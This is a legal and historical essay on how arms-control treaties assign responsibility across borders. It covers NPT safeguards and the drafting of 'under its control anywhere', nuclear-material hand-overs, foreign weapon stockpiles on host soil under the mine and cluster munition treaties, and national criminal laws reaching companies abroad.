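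A text of 1 September 1967 broke part of the deadlock. It applied safeguards to activities in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, "or carried out by it anywhere". The declassified American history of the talks, which the U.S. Department of State released in 2018, presents this text as a Soviet compromise. But Bunn, who led the American side in informal talks with two Soviet delegates, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that their joint text grew out of his own rough draft. Neither side had permission to change its position, so each agreed to report the text to its capital as the other's proposal. If this was the September text, as seems likely, we cannot tell from the official record who wrote "carried out by it anywhere".

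Taken literally, "by it" covers only what the state itself does. The American delegation read the phrase more broadly, as "ownership amounting to clear control, or complete domination of the activity by other means". That reading alarmed some European allies because West Germany and other Euratom members had, or might want, shares in nuclear plants in France, a nuclear-weapon state that did not intend to sign the treaty. Albert Willot, the Belgian observer at the talks, feared that the American reading would in effect bar these members from building and controlling such plants, since France would not admit inspectors under the treaty. He preferred the Soviet interpretation, under which safeguards would not apply in France at all. The Dutch and the Germans wanted to delete the phrase.

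The Americans considered replacing the wording with "under its jurisdiction or control". By October they had decided that they could hardly argue for dropping it, because it prevented evasion and the 1963 test ban contained similar language. Instead, they planned to seek an understanding that it applied only to facilities under the "dominant and effective control" of a non-nuclear-weapon state.

On 2 November Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the American arms control agency, handed the Soviet delegation what became the final wording, "carried out under its control anywhere". He rejected a Soviet suggestion of a tacit exception for nuclear-weapon states. According to the U.S. Department of State's history, he reasoned that a state can make sure safeguards apply to an activity abroad if it controls that activity, but not otherwise, whatever the treaty requires.

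On Fisher's argument, a state controls a facility if it is able to dictate what happens there. This test also gives a sensible result for France. The Soviets had said they did not expect safeguards at a joint Franco-German facility in Grenoble. On Fisher's reasoning, that facility would fall outside the clause because West Germany could not dictate what happened there. Its location in France would not matter, so a plant in France that West Germany did run would be covered.

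The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, apparently accepted that the new words covered jointly owned Euratom facilities in Belgium. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Belgium was a non-nuclear-weapon state whose own duty would cover anything on its territory once it joined the treaty.

Italy raised the harder problem of private companies. Its representative worried that the phrase might drive nuclear activities to countries outside the treaty, and its foreign ministry said that the difference between government and private activities would become an issue. The Americans replied that they intended no new distinction. Outside a state's territory and jurisdiction, they said, safeguards were required only if the activity was under the state's control. But they presumed that states exercised some control over private nuclear activities, and cited American export licences as an example.

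In this reply, the Americans probably meant that private ownership does not by itself take an activity out of a state's control. The reply could also mean that a government controls a private plant abroad whenever the plant depends on exports that the government licenses, which would make many home states responsible for their companies' foreign plants. That reading is less likely because a government cannot run a plant through export licences, and the Americans had proposed "dominant and effective control" only a month earlier. The reply was also only one government's answer to an ally. When the two superpowers explained Article III publicly in January 1968, the statements reproduced in the history did not define control, and no well-known case since then has depended on the word's meaning.

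### Counting material

Nuclear safeguards rarely need to rely on control because they can follow the material itself. Shaker describes a system that measures the flow of nuclear material within plants, between plants and between states. It covers a state's peaceful nuclear activities as a whole, whereas the IAEA's earlier agreements covered individual facilities or supplies.

The accounting resembles a warehouse's. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 150 kg, ships out 130 kg and finds 419 kg in its stores at the end:

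400 + 150 − 130 − 419 = 1 kg unaccounted for

A missing kilogram of plutonium may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes. At a very large plant, measurement error alone can exceed the amount needed for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency therefore backs up the count with seals, cameras and inspections.

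Full accounting starts once nuclear material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, and ends when the material has been used up or diluted beyond practical recovery. Uranium producers such as Australia and South Africa resisted starting at the mine, and the standard agreement exempts mining and ore processing. Unprocessed ore can be worth stealing too. Shaker mentions 200 tons of uranium ore that disappeared from a sea shipment in November 1968, reportedly into Israeli hands. Even the later rules would probably not have required full accounting for such a cargo.

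### The hand-over rule

The standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, came out of an IAEA committee in which more than 50 countries took part between June 1970 and March 1971. Under paragraph 91, when material crosses borders, the exporting state is responsible for it until the recipient state takes over. The two governments choose when that happens, but it can be no later than the material's arrival at its destination. A third state does not become responsible merely because the material crosses its territory or waters, or travels on its ships or aircraft.

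"Responsible" has a limited meaning here. It identifies the state that must account to the IAEA for the material under its safeguards agreement. It does not decide who pays if the cargo leaks, or who must guard it against thieves. (A separate convention on physical protection, which states finished drafting in 1979, deals with guarding nuclear material during international transport.)

Take a shipment of 10 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%, a typical level for power reactors. Both the exporting and the recipient state are non-nuclear-weapon states with standard agreements. Advance notice is compulsory above one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it equals the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

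10,000 × 0.04² = 16 effective kilograms

The exporting state must notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before workers prepare the uranium for shipping. The notice names the recipient state and the point where responsibility will pass. The two governments might choose, for example, the moment when a crane unloads the containers in the recipient's port. Inspectors may check and seal the containers but may not delay the shipment. The recipient state must send its own notice no later than the day it becomes responsible.

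| Stage | Whose territory or flag | Responsible state |
|---|---|---|
| Workers pack the uranium at the enrichment plant | Exporting state | Exporting state |
| The ship crosses the high seas | Flag of a third state | Exporting state |
| The ship stops overnight in a foreign port | A fourth state | Exporting state |
| A crane unloads the containers | Recipient state | Recipient state, from this moment |
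| A train delivers them to the fuel factory | Recipient state | Recipient state |

If the cargo disappears in the foreign port, the exporting state must explain the loss to the IAEA, even though the cargo was in another state's harbor and on another state's ship. If the governments had chosen the exporter's dock as the hand-over point, the recipient would have been responsible for the whole voyage. If they had not chosen a point, responsibility would have passed when the cargo reached its destination. In each case, exactly one state is responsible at any time.

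The hand-over rule is much simpler than the International Law Commission's rule for concurrent jurisdiction, which can leave several states responsible at once. This is partly because it ignores most of the possible links between a state and the cargo. The flag state and the transit state both have jurisdiction over the cargo in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't make either of them responsible under the rule. Only the sending and receiving states can be responsible, and responsibility passes from one to the other at a single moment.

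Under paragraph 12, the IAEA ends safeguards under the exporter's agreement only when the recipient has taken over responsibility for the material, and it keeps a record of each transfer and of any new safeguards on the material. The exporter and the recipient each measure or record the same batch, so a difference between their figures shows up in the accounts. If an incident or a long delay suggests that material may be missing, the responsible state must send a special report.

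The chain of responsibility can end when material reaches a nuclear-weapon state. If safeguards will not apply to the material there, paragraph 94 requires the exporting state to arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months. After that, nobody has to account to the agency for the material. The rule therefore guarantees a responsible state at every moment only while the material moves between states with full agreements.

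### One owner, four host states

None of these rules depends on who owns the material. In 1967 the American negotiators pointed out to the Soviets that Euratom was the legal owner of the fissionable material in peaceful use in its member countries. According to the U.S. Department of State's history, national officials needed Euratom's permission to enter four of its facilities in their own countries. Article III still placed the duty on the member states.

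Article III(4) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states conclude safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States". Bunn compares Euratom's inspectors in the intended arrangement to a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA's to outside accountants who check their work. Euratom, its non-nuclear-weapon members and the IAEA signed a joint agreement along these lines in 1973.

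Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, shows how the rules treat a multinational owner. It grew out of a treaty that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in 1970 to jointly develop gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities share the rest. The parent company is English, and its plants are at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico.

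Safeguards assign each Urenco plant to the state where it is located. The Netherlands must accept safeguards at Almelo, and Germany must accept them at Gronau, both through the joint agreement with Euratom. Article III(1) does not require safeguards at Capenhurst or at Eunice, New Mexico, because Britain and the United States are nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's rights at those plants come from voluntary agreements. Urenco can therefore run the same kind of machine under a treaty duty in one country and a voluntary offer in another. If Urenco ships uranium from Almelo to Eunice, responsibility for the material passes from the Netherlands to the United States, even though it stays within one corporate group.

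The words "under its control anywhere" would not make the Dutch government responsible for the plant in New Mexico if they are read as the American delegation read the earlier phrase in 1967. On that reading, ownership counts only when it amounts to clear control, and a one-third share in the parent company falls well short. The three founding governments do supervise the technology through a joint committee, so one could argue that they control it together. But the treaty refers to "its control", in the singular, and has no rule for shared control. This gap usually does little harm, because the host state's duty covers the plant anyway. If three governments shared a plant in a country outside the treaty, though, quite possibly none of them would have to accept safeguards there.

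### Taiwan

Taiwan is a difficult case because states disagree about whose territory it is. The government in Taipei, the Republic of China, ratified the NPT in January 1970. In 1971 the United Nations transferred China's seat to the People's Republic, and the IAEA's board followed in December. When Beijing joined the NPT in 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state, it declared Taipei's ratification void. The IAEA does not treat Taiwan as a state, so it has no ordinary NPT safeguards agreement with Taipei.

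If Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, as Beijing claims, then Article III(1) oddly requires no safeguards there. The article requires safeguards only of non-nuclear-weapon states, and China is one of the five states the treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons.

The IAEA nevertheless inspects Taiwan's nuclear material and reports on it every year. It does so under a 1969 agreement with Taipei and a December 1971 agreement with Taipei and the United States, the island's main nuclear supplier. Agreements of this older type cover particular material and equipment, but in practice Taipei has accepted safeguards on everything and, since the 1990s, the stricter measures of the Additional Protocol. This fits Rockwood's point that safeguards rest on consent, which here comes from the authorities who actually control the reactors, whether or not other governments recognize them as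 a state.

The arrangement has also depended on American pressure. The United States regards Taipei as bound by the NPT. In 1988, after the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute defected with evidence of weapons work, it made Taipei shut down a research reactor that could have produced plutonium. A supplier with less influence might not have been able to force the shutdown, and the other parties to the NPT had no accepted way to hold Taipei to the treaty.

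### Declaring research

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site where they had been checking declared material. The declared material had told them little about the rest of the site. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors more information and wider access, including on research that uses no nuclear material. (Research that does use it already falls under the ordinary accounting.)

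Article 2 has two different tests for this research. Under Article 2.a(i), a state must describe and locate research on the nuclear fuel cycle "carried out anywhere" if any of four links exists:

- The state funds the research.
- The state specifically authorizes it.
- The state controls it.
- Somebody carries it out on the state's behalf.

Article 2.b(i) covers research that has none of these links, which is mostly private. The state must make "every reasonable effort" to report it, but only if the research takes place in that state and concerns enrichment, reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel) or the processing of certain highly radioactive waste. The protocol excludes basic science and medical uses altogether.

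The first test is unusually broad for an arms-control treaty, because it applies abroad and a single link between the state and the research is enough. A state that pays for research must declare it even if it has no power over the laboratory. The phrase "specifically authorized" presumably means permission for the project itself, so an ordinary business licence would not count. The protocol doesn't define "controlled", so it is unclear whether a government shareholding would be enough. The question may never arise for centrifuge research at a company like Urenco, since the technology is secret and governments have to approve much of the work anyway.

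Suppose a ministry in one country pays a university in another to test materials for centrifuge rotors, without using any uranium. Both countries have an Additional Protocol. The ministry's state must declare the project because it is funding the work. The host state must also declare the project if it specifically authorized it. Otherwise, the host state must make every reasonable effort to report it, because the subject is enrichment. Both states may therefore report the same project, which is harmless and even useful because the IAEA can compare the two reports.

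If a private company, rather than the ministry, paid its own foreign subsidiary to do the same tests, the company's home state would not have to declare anything unless it specifically authorized or controlled the research. The host state would only have to make a reasonable effort to report it. If the subsidiary studied reactor design instead of enrichment, the host state would not have even that duty. If the host state had no Additional Protocol, nobody would have to tell the IAEA about even the enrichment research. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but accepting one is voluntary, and as of 2025 Brazil, which enriches uranium, had not done so.

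Inspection is also weaker. The IAEA can ask to visit a declared research site, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. A state that funds a project abroad may be able to hand over contracts and reports, but it cannot open a laboratory in another country to inspectors.

Could the protocol have copied the hand-over rule? Probably not, because the rule depends on a physical fact about uranium: a given kilogram is in only one place at a time. When it arrives in one country, it has left another, and a missing kilogram leaves a gap in somebody's accounts. Knowledge can be copied. A design can reach a second country without leaving the first, and a team in three countries can work on it at once, so there is no moment at which the first state's responsibility should end. (A training run is like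 research in this respect, although the chips that perform it can be counted.)

The most damaging example comes from Urenco's history. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm subcontracted to Urenco's Dutch partner. He had access to secret centrifuge designs, and at the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan, where he used what he had learned to build up an enrichment program for nuclear weapons. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Even a perfect count of the uranium at Almelo would not have revealed the loss, because what Khan took was information.

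## What happens when one state's facility stands on another state's soil?

The hand-over rule for uranium works because the cargo leaves one state and arrives in another. A military base that one state runs on another's soil stays linked to both. The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for this case. The later treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have none as detailed, so governments with American stocks of these weapons on their territory had to decide for themselves what "jurisdiction or control" meant.

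### Who must let the inspectors in

Part I of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines two roles. Under paragraph 8, the "Host State" is the state on whose territory another state, which is a party to the treaty, has a facility. The host need not be a party. Under paragraph 12, the "Inspected State Party" is either the party that has the inspected place on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control, or the party whose facility on a host's territory is inspected.

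Taken alone, paragraph 12 could apply to both states at once, but Part II of the annex divides the duties between them. Suppose state A runs a laboratory for chemical defense on a base in state B, and both are parties to the treaty. Under paragraph 19, A has the rights and duties of the inspected state, so A must open the laboratory and answer the inspectors' questions. B must "facilitate the inspection" and provide the support the team needs to finish its work on time. Any other party whose territory the team has to cross must let it through.

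Other paragraphs give B more of a say than this suggests. The OPCW must notify both states at the same time (paragraph 34), and it may send only inspectors both have accepted (paragraph 9). Either state can therefore keep a particular inspector out, but only by objecting before the notice arrives.

The rules change if one of the two states is outside the treaty:

| Whose facility | Whose soil | Who must secure access | If access fails |
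|---|---|---|---|
| Party A's | Party B's (paragraph 19) | A, with B's help | No special excuse |
| Party A's | A non-party's (paragraph 20) | A | A must show that it took all necessary measures |
| In a place under a non-party's jurisdiction or control | Party B's (paragraph 21) | B, with the duties of both roles | B must show that it took all necessary measures |

In the first two rows, the state that has the facility is responsible for it, and the host state has only a supporting role. In the third row, the state that has the facility has no treaty duties, so the host state bears all the responsibility, even though it may have no access to the building.

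"All necessary measures" is a demanding standard because a state that fails to get the inspectors in must itself show that it did everything necessary. Under an ordinary duty of due diligence, the complaining state would normally have to prove negligence. The annex doesn't list the measures, and what counts must depend on the case. A state that chose to build a laboratory in a country outside the treaty can always close it, but the state in the third row may not have that option. For example, most governments regard the Golan Heights as Syrian territory under Israeli occupation. Syria is a party to the CWC and Israel is not, so on that view paragraph 21 would require Syria to do what it can to get inspectors into an Israeli facility there. Realistically, Syria could only ask, complain and keep a record of its requests.

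Paragraph 12 also says that the state in this last position is not an "Inspected State Party", so it probably takes on the duties of that role but lacks some of the rights, such as the right to object to inspectors' questions.

The annex never defines what makes a facility a state's own. A military laboratory needs no definition, but a commercial plant in which a foreign government holds shares would revive the negotiators' dispute over part-owned companies. Article VI, which assigns industrial plants to states by location, would probably settle it in favor of the host. There is little precedent for applying these paragraphs. Their hardest test would be a challenge inspection, which one party to the treaty can demand of another at short notice, but no state is known to have requested one.

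### American landmines in five countries that had banned them

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty gives each party four years to destroy its stockpiled antipersonnel mines or ensure their destruction. Article 4, reproduced in Landmine Monitor's *Global stockpiles of antipersonnel mines*, covers mines that a state "owns or possesses, or that are under its jurisdiction or control". The CWC's drafters had applied "jurisdiction or control" to places because they could not agree on what it means to control a thing. Five years later, the mine-ban drafters applied the phrase to things again, and the same disagreement soon returned.

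The United States never joined the treaty, but it kept mines at bases in countries that had. Landmine Monitor's *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002), a fact sheet that Human Rights Watch prepared for a meeting on the treaty, lists five of them:

| Host | American mines | What the host did or said |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 123,000 | Agreed with the United States that the mines had to leave by 1 March 2003 |
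| Japan | 115,000 | Denied jurisdiction or control |
| Germany | 112,000 | Denied jurisdiction or control |
| Qatar | 11,000 | Said nothing |
| United Kingdom (Diego Garcia) | 10,000 | Denied jurisdiction or control |

Norway's date was its own deadline under Article 4. Norway may have thought that the duty covered the American mines, or it may have preferred not to argue the point. Either way, it treated the mines' location on its soil as decisive, and the United States removed them, as it had already done in Italy and Spain.

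In 2001 Britain wrote that the American stocks "do not fall under our national jurisdiction or control", so it had no obligations under Article 4 in respect of them. Qatar did not acknowledge that there were mines in the country, though Human Rights Watch had learned of 7,776 of one type there. According to Landmine Monitor's *Antipersonnel Mine Stockpile Destruction* (2003), the mines in Japan, Germany, Diego Garcia and Qatar were still in place in February 2003, so in all four places ownership and actual control of the mines counted for more than whose territory they were on.

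The word "or" makes the British position harder to defend, because a host has to deny both jurisdiction and control. Britain can easily deny control, since American soldiers guard the bunkers. But Diego Garcia was British territory, and a state has authority to make law for its territory. Britain can therefore deny jurisdiction only if the term means the authority to *enforce* law, which a host usually lacks over a foreign army's weapons.

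Britain had another argument, because the mines were on American supply ships at the island. International law makes a foreign government's non-commercial ships immune from the host's enforcement, even in harbor. Landmine Monitor asked what the legal position would be if American forces brought the mines ashore, onto British soil, and loaded them onto aircraft bound for Afghanistan.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines held that a party that let anyone stockpile mines on its territory would violate the spirit of the treaty, but would violate its letter only if the mines were under that party's jurisdiction or control.

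Governments also disagreed about transit, where a foreign army carries mines through a country without storing them there. Thirteen parties, including France, Italy and Spain, considered it illegal, while Canada, Germany, Japan and Norway considered it legal. So Norway wanted the mines out of its storage sites but had no legal objection to their passing through.

### Cluster munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans shells, rockets and bombs that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives, many of which fail to go off and can kill people years later. The United States stayed out of this treaty too. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* describes Article 3 as requiring a party to destroy stocks under its "jurisdiction *and* control". Because both conditions must hold, a host escapes the duty by denying either one. The drafters used "or" in the separate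 duty to clear contaminated land, so a host can argue that the difference was intentional.

Two hosts nevertheless wanted the American stocks gone. *US sending cluster munitions to Ukraine via Germany* (Responsible Statecraft, 2024), by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, reports that the United States withdrew its cluster munitions from bases in Norway and the United Kingdom in 2010. German members of parliament, citing leaked American diplomatic cables in questions to their government, said that Norway had told the United States to remove about 2,500 artillery shells from storage caves and that Britain had asked for removal by 2013 rather than 2018. Britain made an exception for Diego Garcia, where the munitions were on American ships, but each case of storage needed separate permission. The German government declined to comment on other countries' positions.

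Germany signed the convention on 3 December 2008. According to a cable dated the day before and quoted by Cluster Munition Monitor, a senior German arms control official assured American diplomats that the United States could continue to store and transport cluster munitions in Germany. In 2009 the German parliament nevertheless made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to bring cluster munitions into, out of or through the country.

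### The shells from Miesau

In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Germany's foreign minister said her country opposed this because it was a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier thought Germany's opposition was right, but added that Germany could not stop the United States in the present situation.

Opposition MPs then asked whether the shells were coming from Germany. In a written reply that September, the federal government said it knew nothing about American stocks beyond media reports, and nothing about transit (Bundesregierung, 2023). When the MPs asked whether German law banned transit, it referred them to the wording of the law. In a reply of 19 July 2024, it again said it had no knowledge of its own (Bundesregierung, 2024). It declined to say whether it had ever asked the United States to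 remove such munitions, replying that it does not discuss confidential talks.

Six days later the German broadcaster ARD reported that a US Army spokesperson had confirmed in writing that two types of cluster shell were stored at Miesau, an American depot in Rhineland-Palatinate. According to ARD, shells from the depot had travelled through Germany and Poland to Ukraine. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) counts seven announced American transfers between July 2023 and October 2024, and says that some of the weapons crossed Germany.

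*US military stockpiles cluster munitions in Germany* (2024), a news report on the broadcast, gives conflicting accounts of whether the German government knew about the shells. The US Army said it coordinated every movement with the German military's transport control center and gave the center precise documentation of the loads. The German defense ministry said it received only a rough classification, which did not reveal the type of ammunition.

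The ministry's account is possible. The government had told MPs in 2023 that the standard shipping names on dangerous-goods papers for military flights each cover several kinds of munition, and that applicants did not have to name the exact kind. But it could have asked for that information. American forces applied for 4,053 notifiable road transports in Germany in 2023, and a question about cluster munitions would have been a small addition to the form. (A government that never asks what a foreign-owned data center is computing could plead the same ignorance.)

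The argument about bases does not help Germany here, because a host can say that a bunker behind an American fence is outside its jurisdiction and control but can hardly say so of a German road or railway. This may be why the government pleaded ignorance in both replies and never argued that the convention did not apply to the shells. The shells reached Ukraine, so in practice the state that owned and actually controlled them got its way, but Germany gave no public legal justification for this.

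Campaigners rely on the convention's assistance ban, which applies whether or not the host has jurisdiction or control. Wareham (2024), in *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions 12th Meeting*, counted securing, storing or transporting another state's cluster munitions as banned assistance. Her organization's researchers had listed Germany among 35 states that considered transit and foreign stockpiles illegal. They relied on German law because Germany had never made a formal statement, and they removed Germany from the list after the broadcast. Even so, the position in the campaigners' own yearbook, Cluster Munition Monitor, is that no party, Germany included, has engaged in prohibited activities since 2008.

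### Law or loyalty?

Hosts may read the clause narrowly to avoid a quarrel with an ally. The German evidence fits this explanation well. An official reassured the Americans a day before Germany signed, the president said openly that Germany could not restrain the Americans, and the government cited confidentiality when MPs asked whether it had told them to remove their munitions.

But the hosts do have a legal case. A foreign army's weapons are immune from seizure, so a host has no lawful way to destroy them itself. Article 21 of the 2008 convention also lets parties cooperate militarily with states that may use cluster munitions. It does not authorize a party "to itself stockpile or transfer" them, but a host can plausibly argue that "itself" excludes an ally's stocks from this restriction. Wareham replies, also plausibly, that Article 21 permits only participation in joint operations and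 cannot override the ban on assistance, particularly since it also requires parties to discourage the use of cluster munitions.

The hosts are least convincing when they suggest that they have no authority over the bases. NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces obliges those forces to respect the host's law. Under the supplementary agreement for Germany, German law generally applies to the use of the bases, with exceptions for a force's internal affairs. More importantly, the mines are there with the host's permission. A host may be unable to destroy them, but it can ask for their removal, as Norway did.

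Britain's record is the best test, because the ally was the United States each time. Britain denied any duty under the mine treaty, whose "or" made a denial difficult, but asked for the munitions to leave under the cluster treaty, whose "and" made a denial easy. That is the opposite of what the wording would predict. General loyalty to the United States can't explain the difference either, since it was much the same in both cases. The law left the hosts a choice, and their decisions may have depended on how badly the United States needed the particular stock. Britain made its exception for Diego Garcia, a major base for American operations in Asia, and Miesau is one of the largest American ammunition depots outside the United States. This explanation rests on few cases and partly on leaked cables, but it fits them better than wording or loyalty alone.

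### Weapons left behind

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to destroy any chemical weapons it abandoned in another country after 1 January 1925 without that country's consent. This duty does not depend on where the weapons are, who owns them or who controls them now.

The main case is the large number of chemical shells that Japan's army left in China at the end of the Second World War, many of them buried. The biggest site is Haerbaling in the northeast, where Japanese estimates were as high as 300,000 or 400,000 munitions. In August 2003, construction workers in the city of Qiqihar dug up drums of Japanese mustard gas, which killed one person and injured more than forty.

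The chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China lie on territory that China fully controls and Japan has not held for eighty years. But in a 1999 memorandum Japan accepted the duty to destroy them, and it pays for the work, while China provides access and cooperation. Responsibility was thus based on past conduct rather than present control. The treaty's original deadline was 2007, but the destruction plant at Haerbaling started only in 2014, and the two governments' plan now runs to 2027. Japan cannot dig anywhere in China without Chinese agreement, so even a clear assignment of responsibility leaves the responsible state dependent on the host.

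Consent is the condition most likely to cause trouble. The United States tested chemical weapons on the Panamanian island of San José in the 1940s, after Panama had agreed to let it use the island, and left some bombs there. The two governments argued for years over who was responsible before the United States destroyed eight of the bombs in 2017. A similar rule for cluster munitions would not have covered the shells at Miesau, because the American army was there with Germany's permission.

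### Land that a state cannot reach

Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty must also clear mines already in the ground. Landmine Monitor (2023) summarizes the duty as covering mined areas "under their jurisdiction or control", with ten years to finish. The phrase applies to places here, as it does in the CWC.

Cyprus joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2003, so its deadline for clearing minefields was 2013. It cleared the minefields it could reach. The others are in the north of the island, which Turkish forces have held since 1974. Almost every government recognizes the north as Cypriot territory, but Cyprus has no power there.

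Cyprus has repeatedly asked the other parties for more time to clear mines, on the ground that it lacks effective control of the remaining areas, and they have agreed. The treaty lets a state cite circumstances that prevent it from clearing mines. Cyprus could instead have argued that the clause did not cover land it did not control, and declared its clearance complete. By asking for extensions, it accepts that jurisdiction alone is enough to create the duty, and the extensions keep it from being in breach. Cyprus has an obvious interest in this reading, since declaring that the north was not its responsibility would weaken its claim to the land.

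Turkey has been a party to the Mine Ban Convention since 2004. The phrase "jurisdiction or control" should make Turkey, as well as Cyprus, responsible for clearing mines in northern Cyprus, because Turkey controls the area. The European Court of Human Rights has held Turkey responsible for human rights there on the basis of its effective control. But Turkey regards the north as a separate state, and its own requests for more time to clear mines have concerned mines in Turkey. Cyprus is therefore the only one of the two that accepts the duty to clear the north, and it cannot do so without control of the area.

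Moldova may have had a similar problem with stockpiles. It is a party, but Russian troops are stationed in its breakaway region of Transnistria, and in 2002 Landmine Monitor could not establish whether the troops had mines there.

Such a duty can also discourage a state from joining a treaty. Cyprus signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions but has not ratified it. According to Cluster Munition Monitor, Cyprus has said since 2013 that it cannot ratify until it resolves "the special security situation on the island".

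## How does a duty on a state reach a company that works abroad?

Norway got American mines off its soil through an agreement with another government, but a government needs a law to bind a company. Arms-control treaties leave each state party to write its own. As CBW Events remarks in its reporting on the 2025 biological weapons talks, a treaty without effective national measures is little more than a declaration of intent.

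### From the treaty to the factory

Suppose a British company makes a Schedule 2 chemical at a plant in England. The Chemical Weapons Convention affects the plant only once Parliament has passed a statute. The government also names a national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. Every year the company tells this office what it has made and what it plans to make, and the office puts the figures into the national declaration. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) tracks declarations of both past and planned activities. The OPCW then chooses plants to inspect, and the statute requires the company to let the inspectors in. A company that wants to make Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, must first get a licence. Making a chemical weapon is a crime, with a maximum sentence in Britain of life in prison.

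Several thousand plants worldwide are open to inspection, but inspectors see only a small share of them. Britain's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports "restoring 241 industry inspections", which implies that the OPCW had been carrying out fewer. The system therefore depends heavily on companies reporting truthfully to their own governments.

If the company opens a second plant abroad, British licences, declarations and inspections do not apply there. If the host state is a party to the treaty, its national authority takes over; otherwise, nobody does. The home state's criminal law can still cover what its people and companies do abroad, and its export controls can cover what they send there.

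### Three criminal laws compared

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to extend its criminal law to acts abroad by its nationals, but this covers only individuals, not companies. Britain went further in section 3 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which applies the main offences to acts abroad by British nationals, Scottish partnerships, and companies and other bodies incorporated anywhere in the UK. A British company that makes nerve gas through a foreign branch therefore commits a crime in Britain. The section does not cover a subsidiary incorporated abroad, even if its British parent owns all of it.

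Britain narrowed that gap in 2001. Section 50 of an antiterrorism act, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Assisting or inducing certain weapons-related acts overseas* (2001), makes it an offence to aid, procure or incite someone who is *not* a "United Kingdom person" to do abroad what would be a chemical or biological weapons offence for a British person. This needed a separate offence, presumably because helping someone is normally a crime only if the act itself is a crime, and the foreign subsidiary's act is not a crime under British law. Under section 50, a parent company that sends designs or orders the work is guilty, but the law still doesn't reach the subsidiary, and it probably doesn't reach a parent that knows about the work and does nothing.

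A company's place of incorporation matters even within Britain's own dependencies, several of which are popular places to register holding companies. Section 3 did not cover Jersey companies until the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998* extended it to them in December 1998. *The Chemical Weapons (Overseas Territories) Order 2005* made similar rules for companies in other British territories. The *Biological Weapons Act 1974* did not cover acts by British people and companies abroad until a 2001 amendment.

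Section 229 of title 18 of the U.S. Code bans "any person", including a company, from making or keeping chemical weapons. It also bans assisting or inducing anyone to do so (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Chemical Weapons*, 2011). The same text defines "United States" to include "all places under the jurisdiction or control of the United States", so Congress copied the treaty's phrase into domestic law.

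Outside those places, according to the text on GovInfo, the statute covers conduct by "a national of the United States". It uses the definition in immigration law, where a national is a citizen or a person who owes permanent allegiance to the country. The better reading is that this leaves companies out, because allegiance is something human beings owe. A prosecutor could still argue that an American corporation is a national, since immigration law uses "person" for organizations as well as individuals. Another clause covers conduct against an American abroad, whoever the offender is. American prosecutors could therefore charge a foreign subsidiary whose gas injured an American tourist, but probably not the American parent's own branch if it had only manufactured the gas.

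Germany is a clearer example of a state whose criminal law covers individuals only. Its War Weapons Control Act makes it a crime for Germans to develop, make or trade in chemical weapons anywhere in the world, or to promote such work. If one of a company's managers commits the crime, the company itself faces only an administrative fine.

| | Citizens abroad | The company's own branch abroad | Its foreign subsidiary |
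|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Covered | Covered | Not covered, but British help is a crime |
| United States | Covered | Probably not covered, unless the victim is American | Not covered, unless the victim is American; help given from American soil is a crime |
| Germany | Covered | No criminal liability; a fine is possible if a manager is guilty | Not covered, but help from Germans is a crime |

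None of the three laws makes the subsidiary's work a crime simply because of who owns it.

A law can also fail to cover people at home. Sims recalls that when Britain drafted the 1996 act, campaigners pressed for what became section 37, which applies the act to public servants, including defense scientists and soldiers, just as it does to everyone else.

### What governments report

In 2012, according to OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012), 116 states parties (62%) had extended their criminal law to their nationals abroad. The number had risen to 131 (68%) in OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024). OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives 132 as of 31 July 2025, still 68%, with another nine states covering their nationals abroad in part. That leaves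 the remainder of the 193 parties:

193 − 132 − 9 = 52 states with no reported law on their nationals abroad

In the 2024 table, Bahrain, Ecuador and Bosnia and Herzegovina have every listed prohibition and penalty at home but no rule for their nationals abroad.

The OPCW's figures do not show how many states cover companies abroad. The OPCW counts a state as having full extraterritorial provisions if its criminal law covers "natural persons possessing its nationality", because that is all the treaty requires. Britain and Germany are therefore counted the same way, although only Britain makes companies criminally liable for what they do abroad.

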